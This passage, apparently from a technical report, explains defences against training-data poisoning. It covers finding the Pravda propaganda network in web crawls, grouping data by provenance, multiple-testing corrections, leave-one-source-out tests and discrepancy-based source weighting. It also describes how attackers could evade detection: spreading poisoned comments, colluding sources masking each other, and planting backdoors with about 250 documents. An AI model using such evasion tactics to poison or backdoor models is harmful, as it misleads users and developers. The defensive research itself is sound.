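Here the defender wants to divide the data by operator. No crawl record names the operator, but investigators can often infer it. VIGINUM started from five sites that shared a server address, a page layout and the same outgoing links. It then used a shared icon and neighbouring server addresses to find 41 more sites, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine. DFRLab found the same Google AdSense code on fourteen news sites and on the website of TigerWeb, the Crimean company that it and VIGINUM link to the network.

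A shared AdSense code can be much stronger evidence of a link between sites than a shared server address. The code determines who receives the advertising money, so unrelated sites have little reason to share one. Several of the server addresses that DFRLab lists belong to Cloudflare, which serves large numbers of unrelated customers from the same address, so a defender who merged sites on that basis would group honest sites with the propaganda. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD at GMF, 2024) helped build the Information Laundromat, an open-source tool that looks for similarities in content and metadata. A developer could do something similar across a crawl, but would have to read the codes from the raw pages, because text extraction removes them.

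The network writes nothing itself, so even its operator is not the origin of the text. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) lists the network's five largest sources as TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT, whose articles the network automatically translates and republishes. On 3 February 2026, twenty of its sites reported a telephone call in which Ukraine's president supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the front was collapsing. All twenty relied on one article from a Belgian radio station that normally covers entertainment, and no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call. Grouping by origin instead of domain would reduce these twenty reports to one.

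Matching hashes of the text wouldn't reveal the common origin, because the reports were in several languages. VIGINUM noticed that the French site names its source at the foot of every article, and a crawler could record that line as a provenance feature. But DFRLab also describes social media channels that translate Russian state media without crediting it, and RT keeps its articles available through mirror sites under other domain names.

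### Looking for the network in training data

Two audits have looked for the network in Common Crawl, with very different results. DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 English-language pages. If all of them were in one monthly release of 2 billion items, they would make up 0.002 percent of it, but that would still be 160 times as many as the 250 documents that can plant a backdoor. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from them, because the training data of the Meta model it used for its other tests ends in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

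In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion documents collected between 2013 and 2024 for pages from 306 domains associated with the network. The search returned 1,966,501 documents for 2024 alone. This audit is hard to compare with DFRLab's because Brandizzi did not analyse English-language pages, the only ones DFRLab counted.

The larger figure probably includes a lot of ordinary journalism. Of Brandizzi's documents, 34 percent were in Ukrainian and 34 percent in Slovak. "Pravda" means "truth", and Ukraine and Slovakia each have an established newspaper with the word in its name, Ukrainska Pravda and Pravda, neither of which belongs to the network. Slovak is also not among the network's largest editions, which Nelly P. lists as English, Spanish, French, German and American. Brandizzi does not say whether the 306 domains include the two newspapers, but began by searching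 for any address that contained "pravda". Brandizzi later judged only 2.68 percent of the documents to be hardcore propaganda.

The same doubt affects a second finding. Brandizzi found 28,918 documents from these domains in Nemotron, a corpus that Nvidia had already filtered. They were more common in its high-quality part (30 per million) than in its low-quality part (2 per million). Brandizzi takes this as a sign that quality filters miss subtle propaganda. But if the list does include real newspapers, a filter that worked properly would produce the same result. In that case, a developer who dropped all 306 domains might wrongly discard much of their Ukrainian and Slovak news.

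### Exclusion lists and live search

Once an operator's domains are known, the simplest defence is a list of domains to exclude, but the list needs constant maintenance. In August 2024, six months after VIGINUM published its 193 names, DFRLab saw 21 new domains appear in one day. Blocking one registered domain would have caught the 28 subdomains that appeared the following winter, but not those 21 domains. CheckFirst, the Finnish company that publishes Nelly P.'s figures, sells a feed of the network's known domains and hosting, updated daily, so developers don't have to track them themselves.

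GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) proposes a regularly updated exclusion list to control what chatbots read when they search the web. Live search needs separate treatment from training data because a chatbot can retrieve a Pravda article published that morning, even if its training data contained nothing from the Pravda network. A developer can also block a domain from search immediately, but removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining.

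In a test on Claude Sonnet 5, a blocklist of 191 sites reduced the number of answers for which those sites appeared in the search results from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34. The number of answers that agreed with the claim in question hardly changed, with 10 under one condition and 13 under the other, and GDI considers these numbers too small to show a difference. One plausible explanation is that the same claims were available elsewhere, such as in the state media that the network copies.

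Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports a similar objection from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard argues that AI companies cannot solve the problem by filtering out sources labelled "Pravda", because other sites also spread the content and new domains keep appearing.

ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 outside websites that had linked to the Pravda network within a year. In a sample of 303 in English, 81 percent treated the article they linked to as credible. In another 5 percent, the link was in a peripheral place, such as a comment section. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found 1,907 links on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Both studies counted links rather than copied text, so they don't show how many false claims the linking pages repeated. But removing only the network's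 own domains would leave all these pages in a training set.

Studies of chatbots disagree about how much the Pravda network influences their answers. NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives 33.55 percent of the time, while *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a rate of 5 percent. Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions asked. In the second study, 34 answers referred to Pravda sites, nearly all of them in response to narrow questions about details that only such sites had covered. The researchers attribute these references to gaps in reliable coverage, arguing that if the network had succeeded in shaping the models, references to it would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

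That argument is reasonable for references, which chatbots mostly find by searching, but not for beliefs absorbed in training. The study also used only 13 prompts. GDI's more recent figures fit the same explanation. GDI asked only about topics that mainstream outlets had ignored, and both chatbots it tested repeated the claims in about 70 percent of their answers. If gaps in coverage are the main problem, discarding a propaganda source will help less than hoped, because the model will still have nothing reliable on that subject to learn from.

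### How segment size affects detection

Suppose an attacker wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus, and every website has 5,000 pages. The poisoned pages make up 5 percent of a site if the attacker puts them all there, but only 0.02 percent of each site if the attacker spreads them across 250 sites.

Grouping affects a test even more than it affects these percentages. Suppose the poisoned pages share a trait that the defender can count, such as praise for a certain brand, and that 1 percent of honest pages have it too. An honest site of 5,000 pages would have about 50 such pages, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 7. The table compares four ways of grouping the same 250 pages. Its last row assumes that 3.4 percent of pages have comments, as in Graf and colleagues' scan, and that the attacker used the comments.

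| Segment | Pages | Expected with the trait | Found | Standard deviations above expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site with all 250 poisoned pages | 5,000 | 50 | 298 | 35 |
| One site with a single poisoned page | 5,000 | 50 | 51 | 0.1 |
| All 250 affected sites together | 1,250,000 | 12,500 | 12,748 | 2.2 |
| Only the pages with comments, from all 250 sites | 42,500 | 425 | 673 | 12 |

Pooling the 250 sites puts their poison in one source, but it also adds more than a million clean pages, whose random variation almost hides the poison. Pooling only the comments from those sites removes most of that variation.

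The defender wouldn't know which 250 sites to pool. If they pooled the comments from an entire crawl of 2 billion pages, those comments would come from about 68 million pages, of which 680,000 would have the trait without any poisoning. An extra 250 would be only 0.3 standard deviations above the expected number. Grouping by page region is the right start against this attack, but it isn't enough to detect so few comments.

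In very small segments, poisoning is hard to distinguish from chance. On a site with 20 pages, a single poisoned page is again 5 percent of the total. But 18 percent of honest sites that size would have at least one page with the trait by chance, so finding one would not show that the site was poisoned. Much of the web consists of small sites, so a defender who groups by domain has to pool them or leave them untested.

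### Nested and combined features

Some provenance features nest inside one another. A page belongs to a hostname, the hostname to a registered domain, and the domain to an operator. Grouping data at a higher level pools more of it, which helps if one party controls everything in the group but dilutes the poison if not. The defender should group the Pravda network's pages by operator, but should divide a large university's website by hostname or even directory, since every department and student may have pages under one domain.

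Page region is separate from this hierarchy, because any site can have comments. The defender can combine it with other features, so that each segment contains only examples that match on all of them. In the earlier example of 68 million pages with comments, suppose the attacker posts all 250 comments in the same week on pages about cars. If 1 in 1,000 of the pages is about cars, and 1 in 100 of those has its comments from that week, the combined segment has 680 pages. Praise for the brand will be more common there, so suppose it appears on 10 percent of honest pages instead of 1 percent. The defender would expect 68 pages with praise and find about 293, which is 29 standard deviations too many.

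The attacker can respond by spreading the comments over a year and over many subjects. This takes longer, which makes the campaign less useful to anyone who wants to affect a particular model before its training data are collected. But it hurts the defender more, because the defender doesn't know which week or subject to examine and has to check them all. A thousand subjects and a hundred weeks give 100,000 segments. Also dividing the data by 20 commenting systems would give 2 million segments, averaging only 34 pages each.

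A defender can avoid some of this work by testing large segments first and dividing only those that look odd. This often saves a lot of work when features are nested, as operator and domain are. But it misses poison that isn't visible in the large segments. It would miss the car comments, for example, because they were only 0.3 standard deviations above expected at the top level.

### Testing thousands of segments at once

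A conventional statistical test flags a result that would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Applied to 100,000 honest segments, it would flag about 5,000. A defender who discarded those segments would lose honest data without removing any poison.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With 100,000 segments, the defender flags only those with a chance probability below 0.05 / 100,000, or 1 in 2 million. The probability of even one false alarm is then at most 5 percent. The threshold rises from 1.6 to 4.9 standard deviations, and even with 10 million segments it would be only 5.7. Poison concentrated in one segment can easily exceed such a threshold. The site with 250 poisoned pages, for example, would be at 35 standard deviations. The main drawback is that the defender misses weaker signals. On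 a site of 5,000 pages, it now takes about 35 poisoned pages to raise an alarm, compared with 12 in a single test.

A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged segments. The defender ranks the segments from the least probable result to the most probable. To allow 10 percent false alarms, the defender finds the last rank k whose probability is at most 0.10 × k / 100,000 and flags every segment up to that rank. If 200 segments qualify, the threshold is 0.0002, or about 3.5 standard deviations, and on average at most 20 of the 200 would be honest. This procedure suits a defender who will inspect flagged sources by hand, but Bonferroni's method is safer if the defender deletes them automatically. Bonferroni's method also remains valid when segments overlap, as they do when features are nested or combined, while the Benjamini–Hochberg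 guarantee can fail for some kinds of overlap.

A defender who tries grouping the data by domain, then by operator, then by page region, and reports only the grouping with the most striking result still has to count all three sets of tests. The defender can instead choose the grouping on half of the data and run the tests on the other half.

No correction helps if the underlying probabilities are wrong, and for web data they easily can be. The calculations above assume that every honest site mentions the brand at the same rate, with only chance variation around it. Real sites differ because some are about cars and others about gardening. Suppose their true rates vary around 1 percent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The number of pages with the trait on an honest site of 5,000 would then have a standard deviation of about 50 instead of 7. The site with 250 poisoned pages would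 fall from 35 standard deviations above expected to 4.9, right at the Bonferroni threshold for 100,000 segments. Collecting more pages from each site wouldn't help, because the sites' true rates would still differ. The defender can do better by comparing car sites with other car sites, and by setting the threshold from segments known to be honest, as Baracaldo and colleagues do.

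## Testing a source by training without it

The leave-one-source-out test grew out of Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence in which Nelson and colleagues measured how a single e-mail affected a spam filter. To test a message, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the mail they already had. They trained one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the test message, then counted how many more validation messages the second filter got wrong. They averaged the result over five random draws.

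They tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 messages stuffed with dictionary words. Training on a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in a validation set. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so any threshold between those figures separates the two kinds perfectly. But 4.4 is still a large drop for an ordinary message to cause. A filter trained on only 20 messages changes a lot when a 21st is added, so attacks are easy to detect but harmless messages can look harmful too. A rule that rejected every message with a negative effect would have thrown out a lot of harmless training data.

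Baracaldo and colleagues test a whole segment at a time by removing it from all the data the defender has collected, whereas RONI adds one message to a small clean sample.

### With a trusted set

Their first algorithm needs a learning method, the untrusted data with its provenance records, a trusted set, and a provenance feature to group by. The line numbers below come from the 2017 paper.

1. Start an empty list of suspects (line 1) and set the trusted examples aside, so that only untrusted ones remain for training (line 2).
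2. Divide the untrusted examples into segments (line 3) and take the segments one at a time (line 4).
3. Train one model on everything except the current segment (line 5) and another on everything (line 6).
4. Compare the two models' accuracy on the trusted set (line 7).
5. If the model trained without the segment is more accurate, add the segment to the list of suspects (line 8) and delete it from the training data (line 9).
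6. After the last segment, return the list (lines 10 to 12).

The defender discards a segment if there is any improvement in line 7, however small. Line 9 deletes the segment immediately, so the defender compares every later segment against a smaller dataset.

The defender can replace accuracy with another measure, and should if the attacker has a narrower aim, since a backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged.

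### Without a trusted set

Checking data by hand takes a lot of work, and sometimes nobody can do it in time, so the second algorithm uses part of the untrusted data for evaluation instead.

1. Start an empty list of suspects (line 1), divide the data into segments (line 2), and randomly put half of each segment in a training set and half in an evaluation set (lines 3 to 6).
2. For each segment (line 7), train one model on the training set without that segment (line 8) and another on the whole training set (line 9).
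3. Find the same source's examples in the evaluation set (line 10) and leave them out (line 11).
4. Compare the two models on what remains (line 12).
5. If the model trained without the segment is more accurate, add the segment to the list of suspects (line 13), and delete the source from the training set (line 14) and from the evaluation set (line 15).
6. After the last segment, return the list (lines 16 to 18).

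Without line 11, a poisoned source's own data could count in its favor. Baracaldo and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation of 200 clean points, each with a number x and a label of 0 or 1. The label 1 becomes more likely as x increases, and the best dividing line is at x = 0. They then added poison from one source, 10 points at x = 10 and 20 points at x = 1, all labeled 0. Logistic regression, a simple method that learns where to put the dividing line, put it at 2.84 with the poison. Removing the source clearly improved the model, moving the line to −0.20.

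| What the defender removes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Verdict on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's training data only | 82% | 78% | Honest |
| Its training and evaluation data | 82% | 93% | Poisoned |

In the first case, the evaluation set still contains some of the attacker's points at x = 1. The poisoned model labels them 0, which matches their false label and counts as correct. The better model labels them 1, which counts as an error. The defender needs the provenance record to identify which evaluation points came from the suspect.

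The paper's algorithm has an error in line 15 that any implementation needs to correct. As printed, the line deletes everything except the flagged source's data from the evaluation set. The paper's prose describes the opposite, and the steps above follow the prose. With the printed version, the defender would score every model on suspected poison alone after the first flag, and could then flag an honest source for making the model worse at reproducing the poison. A second flag would empty the evaluation set. IBM's patent application on the method, *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020), has the same error in line 14 of its listing.

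### Results on simulated devices

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the first algorithm on a simulated network of ten honest devices, which sent only clean data, and two compromised devices, which sent only poisoned data. They trained a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes. They made each poisoned point by taking a clean one, reversing its label and moving it towards the other class.

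The 2017 paper gives the total as 1,000 training points, 200 of them poisoned. The follow-up describes what seems to be the same set-up as 1,000 honest points plus 200 poisoned ones. The second count fits better with 12 devices that each send the same number of points. The researchers measured accuracy on 5,000 separate clean points and averaged over 20 repetitions.

Without a defence, the poison lowered accuracy by about 20 percent. The provenance defence needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence. With 280, it produced a model nearly as accurate as one trained only on the honest data. A calibrated version of RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

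The second test used images of the handwritten digits 4 and 0, and an attack that adjusts each poisoned image step by step to do the most damage. The training set had 120 images, 20 of them poisoned, and again came from ten honest and two compromised devices. The provenance defence helped greatly with 90 trusted images and was nearly perfect with 150, while RONI needed at least 120 to help at all. But a defender with 150 trusted images has more clean data than the 100 honest images in the training set, and could train on those instead. Baracaldo and colleagues don't report how well such a model would have done.

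They also varied the number of examples per device and the share of compromised devices. The table shows some of their results as average accuracy in percent. With two classes, 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Provenance defence | Calibrated RONI | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.44 | 80.18 | 73.47 | 87.32 |
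| 10 | 20% | 50.14 | 75.36 | 50.58 | 90.47 |
| 10 | 50% | 50.00 | 67.01 | 50.00 | 84.61 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.79 | 83.43 | 89.04 | 93.06 |
| 50 | 20% | 62.09 | 72.84 | 65.91 | 92.98 |
| 50 | 50% | 50.00 | 83.25 | 50.00 | 92.47 |
| 70 | 10% | 87.82 | 87.99 | 90.09 | 92.87 |
| 70 | 20% | 67.56 | 79.18 | 72.76 | 92.97 |
| 70 | 50% | 50.00 | 71.97 | 50.00 | 92.63 |

With 10 examples per device and 20 percent of devices compromised, the defence raised accuracy from 50.14 to 75.36 percent, while RONI barely improved it. With 50 examples per device and 10 percent compromised, the defence lowered accuracy from 85.79 to 83.43 percent. Missing the compromised device would have left accuracy at 85.79 percent, so the loss must come from wrongly discarding clean data.

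Baracaldo and colleagues write that, in an experiment with 100 examples per device, neither method helps once half the devices are compromised. But their table shows large gains at 50 percent for all three smaller sizes. At 60 percent, accuracy was still between 57 and 73 percent with the defence, compared with 50 percent without it. In the follow-up, which used 100 examples per device, 300 trusted points and a margin for chance differences, they report gains even with 70 percent of the devices compromised. The evidence therefore doesn't support a cut-off at one half when the defender has a trusted set.

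The gains are erratic, though. With 50 examples per device, the defence reached about 73 or 74 percent accuracy at every level of compromise from 20 to 60 percent, except at 50 percent, where it reached 83.25 percent. Nothing in the method explains that jump, so it is probably chance. I would not read much into differences of a few points elsewhere in the table either.

### Chance differences and the margin

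The 2017 rule flags a segment as poisoned if training without it improves accuracy at all, but small improvements often happen by chance. On a trusted set of 120 points, one changed prediction moves accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which is enough to flag a device that sent only clean data.

Neural networks add a second kind of noise, because training them involves random choices such as the starting values and the order of the examples. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) expresses the result of one training run as the average result for that data plus a random error. A leave-one-source-out test compares two runs, so it measures

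measured effect = true effect + (error in one run − error in the other)

Random variation between training runs can easily be larger than the effect of removing a source. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), accuracy on a standard image test varied between short, otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 0.45 × √2, or about 0.64. If removing a clean source lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on average, a single comparison would still show an improvement 38 percent of the time, and the source would wrongly appear harmful. Averaging the differences from about 40 pairs of runs would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1.

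Research on single training examples supports this. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found that leave-one-out scores are very sensitive to the random starting values, the order of the data and the batch size. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominates estimates of an example's effect, and that most of this noise comes from the starting values. These results overstate the problem for provenance analysis, because a whole segment usually has a larger effect than one example. However, the effect of a small website in a large crawl may be almost as hard to measure.

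Giving both models the same starting values and data order removes some of the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) did this to check a method that estimates influence without retraining. It removed 50 training examples, one at a time, from the data of a small language model and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Pairing may help less in long runs. In the image experiments, when training lasted 32 or more passes through the data, varying one source of randomness produced about as much variation as varying all three. Removing a segment changes the batches the model sees, and that alone may make the two runs diverge.

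The usual remedy is to flag a segment only if removing it improves accuracy by more than some margin. In their follow-up, Baracaldo and colleagues set the margin by experiment. They take a segment's worth of data from the trusted set, train with and without it, and record the difference in accuracy on the remaining trusted points. After 20 trials, they set the margin at the mean difference plus one standard deviation.

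If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 16 percent of honest segments will still exceed that margin. A defender can raise it to three standard deviations, which only about 0.1 percent of honest segments would exceed, but 20 trials provide little evidence about such rare events.

Defenders can try the method without writing it themselves by using the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM started the library and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI branch, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. Its current documentation, *art.defences.detector.poison*, still lists both RONI and the provenance defence, the latter with and without a trusted set. The release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* mention dropping support for two old software frameworks, but don't mention removing either defence.

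The library's default margin for the provenance defence is 0.2, or 20 percentage points of accuracy, which is too high for many attacks. The 10 percent of devices in the table above is one device in ten. Removing that device would have raised accuracy by an average of 19 points with 10 examples per device, 7 with 50 and 5 with 70. All three gains are below the default margin, so the defence would typically have missed the device. Users are better off calibrating the margin on their own data.

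### Order and masking

Even with no noise, testing one source at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model forecasts air quality on days with solvent by using the most common label among past solvent readings. Honest sensors supply 100 such readings with the correct label, "bad". Sensor A supplies 80 with the false label "good", and sensor B supplies 60. The false labels outnumber the correct ones 140 to 100, so the model forecasts good air.

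If the city tests A first, the vote without A is 60 to 100 and the forecast becomes correct, so the city flags A and deletes its data. The forecast is then correct with or without B, so B passes. If the city tests B first, the vote without B is 80 to 100, so it flags B and A passes. In either case, the city flags the sensor it tests first and keeps the other in the network. The remaining sensor's readings don't change this forecast, but the attacker still controls that sensor and can send more.

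Now suppose A and B each supply 150 false readings.

| Data used for training | "Good" readings | "Bad" readings | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 300 | 100 | Wrong |
| Without A | 150 | 100 | Wrong |
| Without B | 150 | 100 | Wrong |
| Without A and B | 0 | 100 | Correct |

Removing either sensor alone changes nothing because each masks the other, so both pass, even if the city has a perfect trusted set and no noise. The city could test pairs, but 20 sensors make 190 pairs, and catching an attacker with three sensors would take 1,140 tests of three at a time. If both sensors stand near the same factory, the city could group sensors by factory instead, which would take far fewer tests.

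Another solution is to add sources instead of removing them. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest, but don't test, a variant that trains one model on part of the trusted set and another on the same part plus the suspect's data, then compares the two models on the rest of the trusted set. If the trusted part held 60 correct solvent readings, A's 150 false ones would outweigh them in training and expose A, whatever B had sent. This is RONI's procedure applied to a whole segment. The variant needs enough trusted data to train a reasonable model, and an honest source that differs from the trusted data may look harmful when the trusted sample is so small.

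Without a trusted set, one colluding source can protect another by adding mislabeled points to the evaluation set. In the follow-up, Baracaldo and colleagues simulate this with the same kind of honest data as before. Device A sends 40 points at x = 5 and device B sends 40 at x = 2.5, all with the false label 0. Together they move the dividing line from 0 to 4.54. When the defender removes A from both sets, the line moves back towards the truth, and B's points in the evaluation set, previously counted as correct, now count as errors. Measured accuracy falls from 89 to 78 percent, so A looks honest.

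The same trick can make an honest device look poisoned. B places its points just beyond the shifted line, where the model misclassifies them. Removing an honest device moves the line further from the truth and past B's points, so the model's output now matches their labels. Accuracy seems to rise, so the defender discards the honest device.

In both of these simulations, the defender could still detect B. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore recommend rechecking every device, whether previously cleared or flagged, each time the defender flags another. They also suggest starting with the devices whose data lie closest to the shifted line, since both attacks need points there. Rechecking doesn't help in the example with 150 false readings each, because the defender never flags a device and so never starts rechecking.

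The version without a trusted set is also less robust to widespread poisoning. In the handwritten-digit test with 12 devices, it improved accuracy over no defence only when fewer than three devices were compromised.

### The cost in training runs

As printed, both algorithms train two models per segment. But the defender doesn't need to retrain the full model each time, because it stays the same unless a segment is deleted, and then the model trained without that segment replaces it. Testing k segments once therefore takes k + 1 training runs. Rechecking after every flag raises this to the order of k², or up to about 144 runs for 12 devices and 10 billion for 100,000 websites.

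RONI trains at least one model for every example, so with 100 examples per device, the provenance defence trains about a hundredth as many models. But Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues report that the provenance defence ran only two to three times faster than RONI, probably because RONI trains each model on just a few examples.

Baracaldo and colleagues propose a test that takes less computation when there are many segments. The defender picks 10 to 20 segments at random, trains on them with and without the suspect, and averages the results of several trials. Among 1,000 equal segments, a suspect makes up 0.1 percent of the data, but beside 15 others it makes up 6 percent, so its effect is easier to see. If computation is proportional to the amount of training data, five trials for each of the 1,000 segments would take as much as 155 full runs, instead of 1,001. The trials are independent, so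 the defender can run them at the same time.

The random segments may contain poison. If 15 percent of sources are compromised, only 9 percent of random sets of 15 will be clean, and masking can occur in the others. If 1 percent are compromised, 86 percent of the sets will be clean. The shortcut therefore suits a large collection with few bad sources.

The defender can also test on a smaller model than the one they plan to release. The endorsement experiment by Graf and colleagues gives this some support, since pretraining left about the same bias in their smallest model as in their largest. The smallest has a twentieth of the parameters, so training it on the same text takes roughly a twentieth of the compute. But the smallest model kept more of the bias after fine-tuning, so a test on a small model can exaggerate the lasting harm. It could also miss an attack that works only on larger models.

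Another way to save work is to divide the training data into separate parts. For comparison, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses a method called SISA, which splits the data into ten shards, trains a model on each, and retrains only the models whose shards lose data. If each source's data sits in a single shard, testing a source means retraining only one of the ten models. However, each model learns from only a tenth of the data.

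Testing segments in groups can reduce the number of training runs the most. A defender with 1,000 segments could divide them into 32 groups of about 31, remove one group at a time, and then test each member of any group that looks harmful. With one poisoned segment, this takes about 64 runs instead of 1,001. But removing the poisoned segment's group also removes about 30 honest segments, and losing their data can hide the benefit of removing the poison. The defender should therefore compare each result with the effect of removing other groups of the same size. Collusion remains a problem because two colluding sources would fall into the same random group only about 3 percent of the time. Grouping segments by operator or location is more likely to put them together.

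Even with these savings, the test takes too much computing to run on every site in a web crawl. If a small stand-in model took one hour to train, testing 100,000 domains one at a time would take 100,000 hours of computing, and repeating each comparison 40 times to average out noise would take 4 million hours. The test is more realistic for a few dozen data vendors or downloaded collections, or for domains already flagged by a method that needs less computing.

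## Measuring how far a source departs from trusted data

When retraining the model for every source is impractical, a defender can compare each source's data directly with a trusted set. This takes one small classifier per source. It also avoids the masking problem, where two poisoned sources hide each other, because each comparison involves only one source and the trusted set.

### How to estimate the discrepancy

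Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, make this comparison using the discrepancy, the largest difference between a model's average errors on the two data sets, taken over all models in a chosen class H. The discrepancy is small if every model in H does about equally well on both data sets, even if the data sets look different. For example, a sensor that reports humidity to an extra decimal place is easy to tell from the others, but the extra digit hardly affects any reasonable forecast. General measures of distance between distributions would count that difference, and Konstantinov and Lampert add that most of those measures are hard to estimate from limited data.

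H may contain infinitely many models, so the defender can't check them one by one. For yes-or-no classification, however, training one classifier is enough:

1. Flip every label in the source's data, and leave the trusted labels alone.
2. Merge the two data sets, weighting them so that each counts equally whatever its size.
3. Train a classifier from H on the merged data.
4. Add its error rate on the flipped data to its error rate on the trusted data, and subtract the sum from 1.

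This works because a model that gets 10 percent of the source's labels wrong gets 90 percent of the flipped labels wrong. Minimizing the sum in step 4 therefore maximizes the gap between the model's error rates on the source's original labels and on the trusted set. If the source agrees with the trusted set, its flipped labels contradict the trusted ones. No model can fit both, so the error rates on the trusted and flipped labels add up to about 1, and the discrepancy is near 0. If an attacker has reversed every label in the source, flipping them restores the correct labels. A good model then gets both sets right, and the discrepancy is near 1.

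The city's rule "solvent means bad air" has an error rate of 10 percent on sensor 7 and 2 percent on the trusted set. After flipping, these become 90 and 2 percent, so step 4 gives 1 − (0.90 + 0.02) = 0.08, the same gap as before. Finding the best classifier exactly is usually too hard, so Konstantinov and Lampert used least squares, a standard approximation that can miss the largest gap.

### Weighting sources instead of discarding them

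Konstantinov and Lampert use the discrepancies to decide how much each source should count in training. They prove a limit on how far the resulting model's error can exceed that of the best model in H. The limit has three parts. One depends on how flexible H is and hardly changes with the weights, so they ignore it. The second is twice the weighted sum of the discrepancies, and the third grows when most of the weight rests on few examples. They therefore choose the weights that minimise

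w₁d₁ + … + w_N d_N + λ √(w₁²/m₁ + … + w_N²/m_N)

Here w is a source's weight, d is its discrepancy from the trusted set, and m is its number of examples. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1.

The first part of the formula favours sources that resemble the trusted set, the second favours using as much data as possible, and λ sets the balance between them. When λ is very large, each source's weight is proportional to its size, which is the same as merging all the data. As λ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the source with the smallest discrepancy. If the defender includes the trusted set as a source, its discrepancy is 0, so the model is then trained on trusted data alone. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the trusted set and checking which value gives the best results on the held-back data.

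Suppose three sources have 1,000 examples each and discrepancies of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40.

| λ | Weight of source 1 | Weight of source 2 | Weight of source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15.7 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 30 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| 60 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 120 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The value 15.7 comes from considering what happens when a small amount of weight, w, moves from the first two sources to the third. The first part of the formula rises by 0.35w, because 0.40 is 0.35 more than 0.05. The second part falls by about λw/√2,000, because the model now learns from more examples. The move lowers the total only if λ is greater than 0.35 × √2,000, or about 15.7. Below that, the method discards the third source.

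With 100,000 examples per source, the threshold would be ten times as high, because a defender with plenty of good data gains less from doubtful data.

### Results on product reviews and animal pictures

Konstantinov and Lampert trained models to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They took each of 957 products in turn as the target, using 100 of its reviews as trusted data and another 500 for testing. The other 956 products were the untrusted sources, with 100 reviews each. The average error was 0.289 with weighting, 0.301 with trusted data alone, and 0.312 with all the data merged. The standard errors were below 0.002, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

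None of these reviews had been poisoned, so the method did better by giving less weight to honest reviews of unrelated products. This is useful, but it shows that discrepancy measures how relevant a source is to the task rather than whether the source is honest.

A second experiment used corrupted data. The researchers divided 30,000 animal pictures into 60 groups of 500, took one group as the trusted set and treated the other 59 as sources. The models had to recognise 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black. In some sources, the researchers corrupted every example in one of six ways:

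- giving every picture the same label
- shuffling the labels
- shuffling the numerical features that describe each picture
- blurring the pictures
- turning 30 percent of the pixels black or white
- swapping red and blue

Testing 85 attributes with six kinds of corruption gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted sources. The table shows how many of these gave the weighting method a clearly lower average error, meaning that the gap exceeded the sum of the two methods' standard deviations. The last column is for a method that trains a separate model on each source and takes the median of the models' predictions.

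| Corrupted sources, out of 59 | Wins against trusted data alone | Wins against merging everything | Wins against the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 115 | 47 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 | 336 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 | 504 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 | 499 |

All the other comparisons in the table were ties. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the method still usually found enough good data to beat the trusted set alone. Methods that follow the majority, such as the median, can't do that. With all 59 corrupted, it tied with the trusted set alone, which is as good as anyone could expect.

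The method did much worse against partial corruption. When the researchers corrupted only a fifth of the examples in each bad source, weighting clearly beat merging in 4 of 3,570 comparisons. Merging probably lost little accuracy at that level of corruption, so there was little to gain. But an attacker who wants a backdoor doesn't need to lower average accuracy and can easily mix a little poison into a lot of honest data. The corruptions were also mechanical, and none was designed to evade the test.

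### Three limits of the measure

Discrepancy is only as reliable as the trusted set. If an inspector took all 300 trusted readings in summer, sensors that report all year would look suspicious, and the city would get a model suited to summer. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it uses the same summer readings.

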